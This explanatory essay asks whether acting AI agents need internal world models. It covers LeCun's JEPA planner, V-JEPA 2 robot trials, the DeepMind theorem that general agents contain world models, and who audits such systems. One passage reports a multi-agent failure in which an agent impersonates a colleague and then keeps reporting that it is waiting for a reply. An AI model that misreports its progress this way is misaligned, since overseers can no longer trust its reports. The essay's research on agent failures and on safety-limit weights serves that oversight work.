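# Do AI systems that act need internal world models, and who should audit them?

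## What changes when an AI system acts instead of answering

In artificial intelligence, a world model is anything that predicts how an action will change an environment, such as a kitchen, a motorway, a website or a hospital's database. A chess program that works out the position after each legal move contains a simple world model, and so does a robot controller that estimates where a cup will end up if the arm pushes it. Control engineers have used such predictors for decades. Interest has spread since language models, the networks behind chatbots, began to carry out tasks as well as write about them. A system that acts can do harm when it wrongly predicts the results of its actions.

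A question-answering model only outputs answers, which a person may or may not act on. An agent chooses an action, carries it out, sees the result and chooses again. Use is shifting quickly towards agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools (functions that an agent can call) and sorted them by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures only roughly reflect what agents did.

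### A clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic has an assistant that runs on a language model. A receptionist asks which of next week's appointments clash, and the assistant lists them. The receptionist checks the list against the calendar, rings a few patients and moves some bookings. Some weeks later, the clinic lets the assistant move bookings itself. Each move now has a 1% chance of making a patient miss essential treatment, perhaps because the notice goes to an old phone number or the new slot is after the patient's deadline for an infusion.

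When the assistant only answered, the receptionist could catch a wrong prediction before it reached a patient. Now it reaches the patient directly unless the clinic adds a check. Many products allow such checks. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a user who lets the company's model Claude read a calendar freely but requires approval before it sends anyone an invitation. The same post says that people start to tune out approval requests when a task needs dozens of them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Later that year, the company began replacing step-by-step human approval with an automated check by default (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

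The two uses also differ in what can be undone. A wrong list has no effect until someone relies on it. The assistant can restore a moved appointment in the calendar within a second, but a patient who stayed home on Tuesday has still missed that day's infusion. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes this as a general problem for agents, because restoring an agent's own records doesn't reverse its effects on outside systems. Anthropic's measurements offer only limited reassurance. Just 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls appeared irreversible, but Claude itself classified them, one call at a time, and nearly half came from software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo. A classifier given only the calendar would probably count moving the infusion appointment as reversible too.

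### Errors over many steps

A 1% risk sounds small, and for one move it may be. If the moves are independent of each other, the chance that all of *n* moves go well is

0.99ⁿ

which comes to about 90% for ten moves, just under 50% for 69 and about 37% for a hundred. A busy clinic could get through 69 moves in a week.

Real agents' errors are not independent from one step to the next. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten language models on tasks of increasing length. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones, whereas steady compounding of errors would have kept it falling. For one model, Qwen3 30B, a formula that assumes independent errors predicted 33.0% success on long tasks, but the actual rate was 22.2%. The paper attributes this gap to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong decision, though an error rate that rises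 during the task would produce the same gap. Newer models can handle far longer tasks, so these success rates are more out of date than the overall pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such work, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

If the clinic's failures all come from one outdated list of phone numbers, most weeks will pass without trouble, more than the formula predicts, and in a bad week a dozen patients will miss treatment together. The average will still be one missed treatment per hundred moves, but the clinic can go longer without noticing the problem.

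Wang and colleagues studied how such errors spread. In one example, an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code is. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else, and spends the remaining 81 turns reporting that it is waiting for a reply. Their main study covers 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agent's state to the moment before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. Claude annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail. A person who reads each answer can stop a mistake before the next step, whereas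 an agent's mistake becomes part of the input to its next decision.

### The same network in both uses

Acting does not require a different network from answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this type as a language model plus a harness, the code that calls the model, runs its tools and feeds the results back to it. Without tools that change things, the same network can only answer.

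A question-answering model may also predict consequences very well. The receptionist could ask what will happen if Thursday's infusion moves to Monday, and get a correct warning that the drug is due by Saturday. The same network, with permission to edit the calendar, might make the move without producing that prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains that a network can pick up some of how the world responds by learning to predict the next word, because the text used to train language models is full of actions and their results. Zhu adds that this training does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar actions or over long stretches. Answering can also cause harm, since a receptionist can believe a confident wrong answer. But when the clinic lets the assistant act, it removes a chance to catch the error, however good the network is.

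### Policies, predictions and lookahead

The standard notation makes it easier to say what the assistant may or may not contain. Let *s* be the present state of the clinic: who has which slot, which treatments are due, which phone numbers still work. Let *a* be an action, such as moving an infusion to Monday. A world model then estimates

P(next state | *s*, *a*)

or, in words, the probability of the next state given the present state and the action. Each such number is a transition probability, the chance that a given state follows when the agent takes a given action in the present state. The 1% in the example is the clinic's real transition probability from "infusion booked" to "infusion missed". A world model supplies an estimate of it, which may be wrong. If the assistant's estimate is 0.01%, it will treat a risky move as a safe one. Agents also rarely see the whole state. The calendar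 does not record that a patient has changed phones, so in practice the prediction starts from the history of what the agent has observed.

A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which an agent turns what it has seen and its goal into an action. Zhu writes it as π(*a* | *h*, *g*), where *h* is the history and *g* the task. A policy gives the probability of an action, and a world model gives the probability of a result. The two fit together by the ordinary chain rule of probability. With *o*′ for the next thing the agent observes,

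P(*a*, *o*′ | *h*, *g*) = π(*a* | *h*, *g*) × P(*o*′ | *h*, *a*, *g*)

The chance of seeing a certain action followed by a certain result is the chance that the policy chooses that action, multiplied by the chance of that result given the action. A network trained to continue records of actions and results learns both factors at once, with no internal boundary between the policy and the predictor.

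That is why the distinction between explicit and implicit world models matters. An explicit world model is a separate part that people can query and test on its own. The clinic might have a program that takes a calendar and a proposed move and returns the chance of a missed treatment. An inspector could run last year's moves through it and compare its predictions with what happened. An implicit world model is predictive knowledge in a system with no separate part for it. An assistant might reliably avoid moving infusions close to their deadline even though nobody can identify the component that makes the prediction.

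An agent is model-free if its developers trained it to act without giving it, or teaching it, a separate world model. The term describes only the training method, so the network may still have learned a world model internally.

Lookahead means predicting the results of several possible actions before choosing one. If an infusion clashes with a routine blood-pressure check, the assistant could estimate the risk of moving each one and the consequences of leaving both for the receptionist. For agents that look several moves ahead, Zhu describes the common precaution of carrying out only the first move, observing what happened and planning again. This limits how much a bad prediction can affect later moves, but it cannot help a patient whom the first move has already harmed.

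### Other things called world models

Researchers and companies also use the term "world model" for other kinds of systems. *Business World Model* (2026) lists as examples video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo, along with World Labs' three-dimensional scenes. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative industries, uses the term for a system that turns a prompt into a scene a viewer can move through. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition and proposes separating predictive world models, which forecast what follows from an action, from generative world simulators, which produce realistic images or sound but may not allow control.

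The practical difference is whether the prediction depends on the action. A network trained on video alone learns what tends to come next, averaged over whatever the people in the footage happened to do. It could produce a lifelike film of the clinic's waiting room on Monday and be of no use in deciding whether to move the infusion there. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about robots. A generator of plausible futures may fail as a world model if those futures do not follow the robot's actions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test called intervention sensitivity, in which changing the action should change the predicted future in a stable and sensible direction. Some video generators do accept actions as input, so the distinction does not neatly separate one type of product from another. The argument about acting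 systems concerns predictors that pass this test.

### Craik and Brooks

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) argued that thinking depends on an internal model. He wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them" and react to situations before they arise. Similarly, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will hold without building it and sending a train across. Such a model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys and levers that looked nothing like a tide, but it combined oscillations in the way that tides do. Craik also wrote that every such model is an analogy and must break down somewhere.

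Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the other side in the 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation". Brooks built robots from layers that linked sensors to movement fairly directly, with no central description of the surroundings, and concluded that it was better "to use the world as its own model". Such a robot looks again instead of consulting a stored map that may be out of date. In a passage reprinted in the retrospective *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks later complained that critics thought the paper rejected all representation. Its main target was the objective model, standard in AI at the time, that tracks every object as a separate entity. A reply, *Intelligence without Robots*, proposed studying agents in software such as operating systems and databases, which is closer to where the clinic's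 assistant works. The assistant can partly follow Brooks's approach by rereading the calendar before each move. But a robot that bumps into a chair can back off, while the clinic learns that a move was harmful only after the patient has missed the treatment. Craik's case is therefore strongest where trying things out is risky, and Brooks's approach works best where it is easy to check the surroundings and correct mistakes.

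### Four questions

The dispute has since grown to include matters that neither of them raised, and people often argue about several at once. One is whether an acting system needs a world model. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that every agent does. Another is whether the system already has one. A theorem about broadly capable agents and experiments on what networks have learned both bear on that question. The two questions can have different answers. The clinic's assistant might do its job adequately by following fixed rules and still contain an implicit world model, and that model might be wrong about the patients who are hardest to reach.

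The holder of a world model is whoever possesses it and decides who may use, inspect or change it. If the clinic rents its assistant, the holder is probably the software company, while the clinic is accountable to the patient. An audit is a check against a stated standard by someone who did not build the system and has enough access to find faults. The company's own tests are not an audit, however careful they are, and neither is an outside inspector's visit if the company shows the inspector only a demonstration. An explicit world model is easier to inspect because it can be tested separately, but the holder still has to give the inspector access.

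## LeCun's case for building a world model into every agent

The best-known argument that acting systems need a world model comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He wants every agent to have an explicit world model, a trained predictor that the agent consults before it acts. He set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. In late 2025 he left Meta to build it at a new company, AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). Its first funding round was reportedly $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

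### From foresight to a built-in predictor

A self-driving system trained by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that taking a bend too fast makes it skid. A teenager slows down without having to crash first, and learns to drive in about 20 hours. LeCun attributes the difference to knowledge that people and other animals pick up mostly by watching, such as that unsupported objects fall and solid ones block each other. This knowledge lets them predict what an action will do and avoid dangerous mistakes in unfamiliar situations. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, which he called "a very bad way to produce an action".

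LeCun then argues that learning to predict the next word does not give an agent this foresight. People learn much of their common sense by handling things and never write it down, so a network trained on text gets only a shallow version. A large language model (LLM) also produces its output one piece at a time, without searching for the sequence of actions that best reaches a goal. LeCun says in an interview that "There's no search in a pure LLM" (LeCun and Manyika 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

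The slides for the Brown lecture, titled *World Models* like the survey mentioned earlier, add an estimate of how much data each kind of learner gets. A language model trains on about 20 trillion words, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

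16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

By this count the child has taken in slightly more. But the count is of raw bytes, so an hour of staring at the ceiling adds as many as an hour of playing with blocks. The estimate does support the more modest claim that video contains a great deal that nobody has put into words. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve…*, reports on an October 2026 study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero, which found that a small model well supplied with data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. A better picture of the world should help an agent if the agent uses it when choosing what to do.

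This is the weakest step in LeCun's argument. Zhu explains that a network can learn some of how the world responds from text alone. LeCun has a stronger case that nothing in this training makes the network use that knowledge before it acts. He acknowledges that some systems generate many candidate answers and score them, but calls these "no longer pure LLMs". Many agents now in use reason at length, and some predict an action's result in words before taking it, so a claim about pure language models may not apply to them.

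LeCun concludes from these two steps that developers should build the predictor in. The *World Models* slides contrast an agent that maps the present state straight to an action with one that searches for actions whose predicted results accomplish the task. The 2022 paper is less strict and describes both a reactive mode, in which a policy acts at once, and a planning mode that uses the world model. Planning is slow, and the agent has only one world model, so it can plan only one task at a time. The agent therefore trains its policy to copy the planner's choices, much as a driver learns to change gear without thinking. In the clinic, the agent would plan the infusion moves carefully and leave routine blood-pressure checks to the policy. LeCun's agent would often act without using its world model, but would have it for unfamiliar situations.

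### How the planner chooses an action

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf while people work nearby. A perception network turns the camera image into an encoding, a set of numbers *s*₀ that represents the scene. Another part of the system, the actor, proposes a sequence of actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, perhaps reach, grip and lift. The world model computes the encoding that should follow each action:

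*s*ₜ₊₁ = Pred(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

A cost module gives every predicted scene a number, with lower numbers for better scenes, and adds them up:

*F* = *C*(*s*₁) + *C*(*s*₂) + … + *C*(*s*_T)

The actor changes the proposed actions until it finds a sequence with a low total cost. The arm carries out the first action, the camera takes a new image, and the procedure starts again, because the cup may have slipped by then. Control engineers call this model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the system learns the predictor and part of the cost from data.

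LeCun's design handles safety through fixed terms in the cost. He insists that neither training nor anyone outside should be able to change them, so that the agent cannot drift towards bad behaviour. For a robot, they might measure excessive force or dangerous heat. He also suggests social terms, such as one that raises the cost when a human is in pain. In the 2026 slides, he calls such terms guardrail objectives and applies them to every predicted scene, not only the last. A plan that gets the cup onto the shelf but hits someone's shoulder on the way would therefore score badly at the moment of contact.

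This protection is only as good as the prediction. If the world model does not predict that a person is about to step forward, the plan scores as safe. The 2022 design has a further gap, which shows up when the cost is written out:

*C*(*s*) = Σ *u*ᵢ ICᵢ(*s*) + Σ *v*ⱼ TCⱼ(*s*)

The IC terms are fixed, and the TC terms are learned estimates of future cost. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights *u* and *v* for each task, and a weight close to zero would switch off a safety limit without changing the limit. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and does not specify how it would break a task into subgoals. An auditor would have to check the predictor and the weights as well as the list of limits.

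Agents that learn world models existed before LeCun's proposal, and he does not claim to be the first to suggest the ideas in it. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned a model of Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules, and used that model to search ahead before each move. Dreamer, a series of systems that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began around the same time, uses its world model mainly to train a policy on predicted experience. The policy then acts without looking ahead. Both MuZero and Dreamer learn from rewards over many trials in games and simulated tasks, whereas LeCun wants a system to learn most of what it knows by watching, before it acts.

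### Why JEPA predicts encodings instead of pixels

A language model can represent uncertainty about the next word by giving a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Nobody can do this for the next frame of a video, because there are too many possible frames. A network that has to output a single frame tends to blur the possibilities together. If a cup might tip left or right, the prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of both. Modern video generators avoid the blur by picking one possible future, but they still have to fill in every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who needs to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the roadside trees.

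LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It encodes the present scene and a later one, and learns to predict the second encoding from the first. The encoder can then drop details that nobody could predict. In the interview with Manyika, LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its temperature and volume and ignores where each molecule is.

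Training can go wrong in a simple way. If the encoder gives the same output for every image, the prediction is always perfect and always useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2, the largest early test of the idea, trains by hiding parts of a video and minimising

‖*P*(*E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖₁

where *x* is the visible part, *y* the full video, *E* the encoder and *P* the predictor. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two encodings, which the training counts only for the hidden parts. *Ē* is a copy of the encoder that changes slowly, as a running average of earlier versions. Training does not adjust this copy directly to make the prediction easier, and in practice that prevents collapse.

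Predicted encodings are harder for a person to check than predicted video frames. A person can look at a predicted frame and notice that a hand is missing. The robot version of V-JEPA 2 represents each frame as a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, about 360,000 in all. An inspector can measure how far a predicted encoding was from the real one, but would need another trained network to find out whether it included the hand. The encoder may also drop details the robot needs, such as a person's sudden step into its path, because they are hard to predict.

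### V-JEPA 2 on robot arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Meta that included LeCun, tested the approach on real robots in *V-JEPA 2*. They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters to predict missing parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. The encoder received no information about actions. The team then froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next encoding from the current one and a robot arm's movement. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. It received no labels for the task or for whether the attempt succeeded.

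The team ran it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in Droid, using a single ordinary camera. They gave it a photograph of the desired result as the goal. The planner scored each candidate movement by the distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal photograph. It tried 800 candidates, concentrated the next batch around the best of them, and repeated this for ten rounds. Planning one action took 16 seconds.

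For comparison, the team tested Octo, a model-free policy that learned to imitate demonstrations. These are the average success rates over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
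| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each rate comes from 20 trials, so a measured 65% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The box results also look odd, since V-JEPA 2-AC did much better at picking up and placing a box than at grasping one, which is part of the same job. Even so, most of the gaps between V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo are too large to be chance, though they do not show that planning caused the difference. Octo had trained on over a million robot recordings but not on V-JEPA 2's million hours of video, so better vision could account for some of the gap.

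Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a video generator they adapted to take the arm's movements as input. Cosmos needed four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates. It reached positions in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place. Having fewer candidates may have hurt its results, but the difference in speed strongly favours encodings for this kind of planning.

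The robot did little planning of its own. In the timed comparison, the planner looked only one action ahead. For pick-and-place, the team decided the order of the stages and supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the final one. The system switched between the photographs after a set number of steps. Such a run has 18 steps, so at 16 seconds each, the robot spends nearly five minutes computing. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

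The system was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, so the model had to infer which direction in the image corresponded to a given movement. The team tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the best score went to a movement only about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after each step can correct such an error when the arm is moving through empty space, but it helps less if the arm has already knocked over a glass. LeCun and colleagues at New York University have since worked on this kind of mismatch. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a world model that adjusts during planning when, for example, the lighting changes or an object weighs less than expected.

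The experiment left out the guardrails, and the planner's score measured only the distance to the goal. The team limited each movement to about 13 cm because the training data contained few larger ones, not for safety. The results are good evidence that a predictor trained mostly by observation can guide a robot arm in a new place. The experiment did not test LeCun's claim that such an agent would also be safer around people.

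### Results from 2026

*RoboJEPA* (October 2026) is the most important follow-up because it removes the intermediate photographs. The planner gets one picture of the final result and has to find the steps in between, including steps that at first do not bring the scene any closer to the picture. Models of every size, even very small ones, had some success on all three real-robot tasks: grasping an object, lifting it, and picking it up and placing it elsewhere. Success generally fell as the tasks became more complex and rose with model size, so the approach still seems to have room to improve with scale, as language models did.

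Other teams found large gains by changing what the model represents. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, succeeded on 86.1% of attempts at a set of robot-arm tasks, against 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of Meta's model. At placing objects, Slot-JEPA succeeded 76.7% of the time and V-JEPA 2.1 never did. Part of the overall gain came from a better predictor, since putting one into V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success to 58.3%. *D-JEPA* (2026) trained its model for choosing between actions as well as for prediction. On two tasks with a physical robot, success rose from 64% to 81% with the same V-JEPA 2-AC planner. A world model can be fairly accurate overall and still rank two actions in the wrong order, so a test of prediction error alone could miss the faults that matter most to an agent.

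This work is still research. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, quotes Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now AMI Labs' vice-president of world models. In September 2026 Rabbat said the company was in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss its product plans. AMI Labs lists "controllable and safe" among its aims, but the robot results above measure only how often a task succeeded.

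### Robot policies without a separate world model

Many robot developers do the opposite and use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models mainly on recordings of successful demonstrations, and the models have no separate part that predicts what a movement will do. One of the best known is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence.

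π0.5's record in tests by rival teams is mixed. In the *RoboJEPA* experiments, it succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place attempts but at none of the attempts to lift an object. A robot normally has to lift an object to place it elsewhere, so the zero may reflect how the team defined success, or what π0.5's demonstrations covered, more than a lack of skill. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) compared π0.5 with a policy that included a latent world model, which works with encodings. π0.5 was better at going to the object named in the instruction, but it often failed because it moved the arm beyond its safety limits. VLA-JEPA rarely broke those limits but tended to pick up the wrong object. This supports LeCun's view that prediction makes action safer, but only weakly, because the finding is an observation from one set of trials and the limits protected the arm. Picking up the wrong object can also be unsafe, for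 example if a robot hands a patient the wrong medicine.

Combinations of the two approaches do well. When *D-JEPA* added its world model to an existing vision-language-action policy, average success on four tasks rose from 61.72% to 76.76%. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) trains a network on top of the frozen V-JEPA encoder to produce actions, in what Zhu calls a world-action model, where prediction and action are learned together. It succeeded in 50.92% of attempts across 24 humanoid robot tasks, more than GR00T N1.6, a policy that had earlier training on robot actions. These results suggest that learning to predict helps a robot, but they do not settle whether the predictor has to be a separate part that the robot consults before each move, as LeCun proposes.

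### Language-model agents that finish paid work

The strongest evidence against LeCun comes from agents that work on computers. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which its work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about 21%.

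In slides from April 2026, LeCun describes agents based on language models as having "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and jokes about how they "work (or don't work)". By November, one such agent was matching professionals on two projects in five. Claude is built on the kind of language model that LeCun advises researchers to abandon, and has no JEPA-style planner. So an agent can do a good deal of valuable work without the component that LeCun says every agent needs. His 2022 claim that language models are capable of only "very limited forms of reasoning" now looks wrong too.

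The score does not show that these agents work without a world model, because there is now a proof that agents which succeed at a wide enough range of goals must have learned one, even if nobody built it in. LeCun would then be right that agents need to predict, but wrong that the ability has to be built in.

The index also doesn't test the kind of work LeCun cares about most, because it uses freelance projects done on a computer. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he granted in July that language models can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video and industrial sensor data. Vision-language-action models, many of which start from a language model, do test that claim. π0.5's 53% on pick-and-place is hard to reconcile with "completely useless", though it is far short of what a robot would need to clear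 a dinner table.

Mistakes also do less harm in this kind of work. An agent that is making a report or a design can try something, look at the result and start again, which is close to Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model. Only the finished work counts toward the index, and a client can reject a bad file before relying on it. The clinic's assistant cannot start again once a patient has missed an infusion. LeCun's argument that an agent should predict the result first still holds for actions that can't be undone. It is less clear whether the predictor has to be a separate part, and no test with its guardrails switched on has yet shown that his own design would prevent the harm.

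## A proof that broadly capable agents have learned a world model

A world model can also develop without anyone building one in. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proved that an agent which succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They also devised a procedure that recovers approximate transition probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the network. The conference version was titled *General agents need world models*. The later word "contain" is more accurate, because the proof concerns information the agent must have, whether or not it uses that information to plan.

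### What the theorem assumes

The proof describes the environment as a finite set of states in which the agent has at least two actions. Each transition probability *P* stays the same over time. The agent sees the whole state, and for a given goal and history it always chooses the same action. It can also get from any state to any other, though it may need many attempts. That last condition excludes permanent harm, so the theory can cover a missed infusion that a clinic can rebook, but not a patient's death.

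Goals describe states to reach or actions to take, either at once, in the next step or eventually. A cleaning robot might have to reach the kitchen eventually and turn on the dishwasher in the step after that. The goal depth *n* is the number of such subgoals in a sequence. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, a good robot looks for the engineer. The proof uses the fact that this choice depends on what the robot has learned about its chances of success.

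The agent can make mistakes, but for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − *d*) times that of the best possible agent in the same environment, where *d* is its failure rate. If the best possible robot would either fix the machine or alert the engineer 80% of the time, a robot with *d* = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. The theorem sets no conditions on how developers trained the agent or what kind of network it uses.

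### How either-or goals reveal a probability

Suppose the clinic's phone list is so bad that 30% of moved infusions end in a missed treatment. A questioner who doesn't know this figure wants to work it out from the assistant's choices, so they give the assistant a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can start with action L and then make ten moves, of which at most *k* end in a missed treatment, or start with action R and then make ten moves, of which more than *k* do. In both cases, the assistant returns to a booked infusion between moves.

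The first action commits the assistant to one alternative. After that, skill makes no difference, because the assistant can always get back to a booked infusion and the result of each move is a matter of chance. The number of misses follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin. For *P* = 0.3 and ten moves, the chances are:

| *k* | At most *k* misses (L) | More than *k* misses (R) | Better first action |
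|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | R |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | R |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | R |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | L |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | L |

A perfect agent switches from R to L at *k* = 3, so the questioner divides 3 by the ten moves and estimates the probability as 0.3. The estimate is exactly right only by luck, since any true probability between about 26% and 35% would produce the same switch. With more moves, the range narrows. A perfect agent switches at the median number of misses, which is never more than one away from the average, so after *m* moves the estimate is off by at most 1/*m*. The questioner can repeat this for every combination of state, action and result to complete the model. The assistant never has to carry out the moves, because only its choice of first action matters.

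An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. With *d* = 0.5, it may choose the worse alternative whenever that alternative's chance of success is at least half the better one's. In the table, it could already choose L at *k* = 2 or still choose R at *k* = 3, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4.

### The error bound and the clinic's 1% risk

Each move adds two subgoals, one for getting to the state and acting and one for the result, and the first action adds one more. Ten moves therefore make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that, for an agent with failure rate *d* on goals up to depth *n*, the error in each recovered probability is at most

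√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*)) )

Take a perfect agent (*d* = 0) and goals of depth 51, which allow 25 moves. For an event as likely as a coin toss the bound is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = √0.01 = 0.1

so the recovered probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. For the clinic's original 1% risk it is

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 50) ≈ 0.02

This error is smaller in absolute terms but twice as large as the probability itself. Deeper goals bring both bounds down:

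| Goal depth *n* | Bound for *P* = 0.5 | Bound for *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| 19,801 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Greater depth can offset a high failure rate. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate (*d* = 0.9) has the same bound at depth 501 as a perfect agent at depth 51. The authors therefore argue that any agent that can pursue very long goals must have learned an accurate model, even if it usually fails.

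The procedure can fail to detect rare events. With 25 moves and a 1% risk, the chance of no misses is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A perfect agent will bet on no misses, and would do the same if the true risk were zero or 2.7%, so the procedure estimates the risk as zero in all three cases. A perfect agent's choices don't have to distinguish a 1% risk from no risk until there are 69 moves, when the chance of no misses drops just below half. An agent with a 10% failure rate can keep betting on no misses up to 74 moves.

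Distinguishing a 1% risk from, say, a 1.5% risk takes far longer goals. For the bound to fall below 0.001, the goal depth has to be about 19,800, which means 9,900 moves. Some agents need fewer, because the bound has to hold for agents of every quality. A perfect agent's estimate is off by at most 1/*m*, so 1,000 moves would be enough for it. But an agent could be excellent at goals with a few dozen steps and have learned nothing about a harm that follows one action in a hundred. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents of limited skill or foresight need only learn the more common transitions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant has learned about the risk, though it may have done so in some other way, for example from text about infusions.

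### Agents that pursue only immediate results

The bound is undefined at *n* = 1 because it involves dividing by zero, so Richens and colleagues proved a separate theorem for agents that only try to reach a state in the next step. Such an agent can perform perfectly without having learned any transition probabilities, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely. If the assistant's only task is to get the next booking accepted, it has to pick the best slot, whether patients accept that slot 90% of the time or 9%.

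The proof uses an environment in which every action has the same effect. Every choice is then equally good, so the agent's choices fit any transition probability from 0 to 1, and nobody could work out the real one by watching the agent. An agent of this type may still contain a world model, but success at its task is no evidence of one. This matters when a developer decides what to reward. If training rewards the assistant only for having no calendar clashes immediately after each move, its success is no evidence that it has learned what happens to the patient on Thursday.

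### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. The agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For each amount of experience, the team trained ten agents, each on a different random run. The team then gave the agents either-or goals of different depths, up to 600, and compared the recovered probabilities with the true ones. These goals were simpler than those in the proof and came with a weaker guarantee.

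The agents did not meet the theorem's conditions. At every depth and level of experience, they failed completely at some goals, which makes *d* equal to 1 and the bound useless. The procedure still worked, with an average error of 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience. As agents learned to handle deeper goals with an average failure rate of 4%, the error fell in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the bound.

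The error fell little beyond depth 50 and was still 0.031 at depth 600. Most of the remaining error probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about a hundred times, and a frequency estimated from a hundred trials is typically off by about three percentage points. Agents with only 500 steps had errors above 0.15 at every depth. The procedure seems to recover what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. An error of three percentage points is small for results that happen a fifth of the time, but it is three times the clinic's 1% risk.

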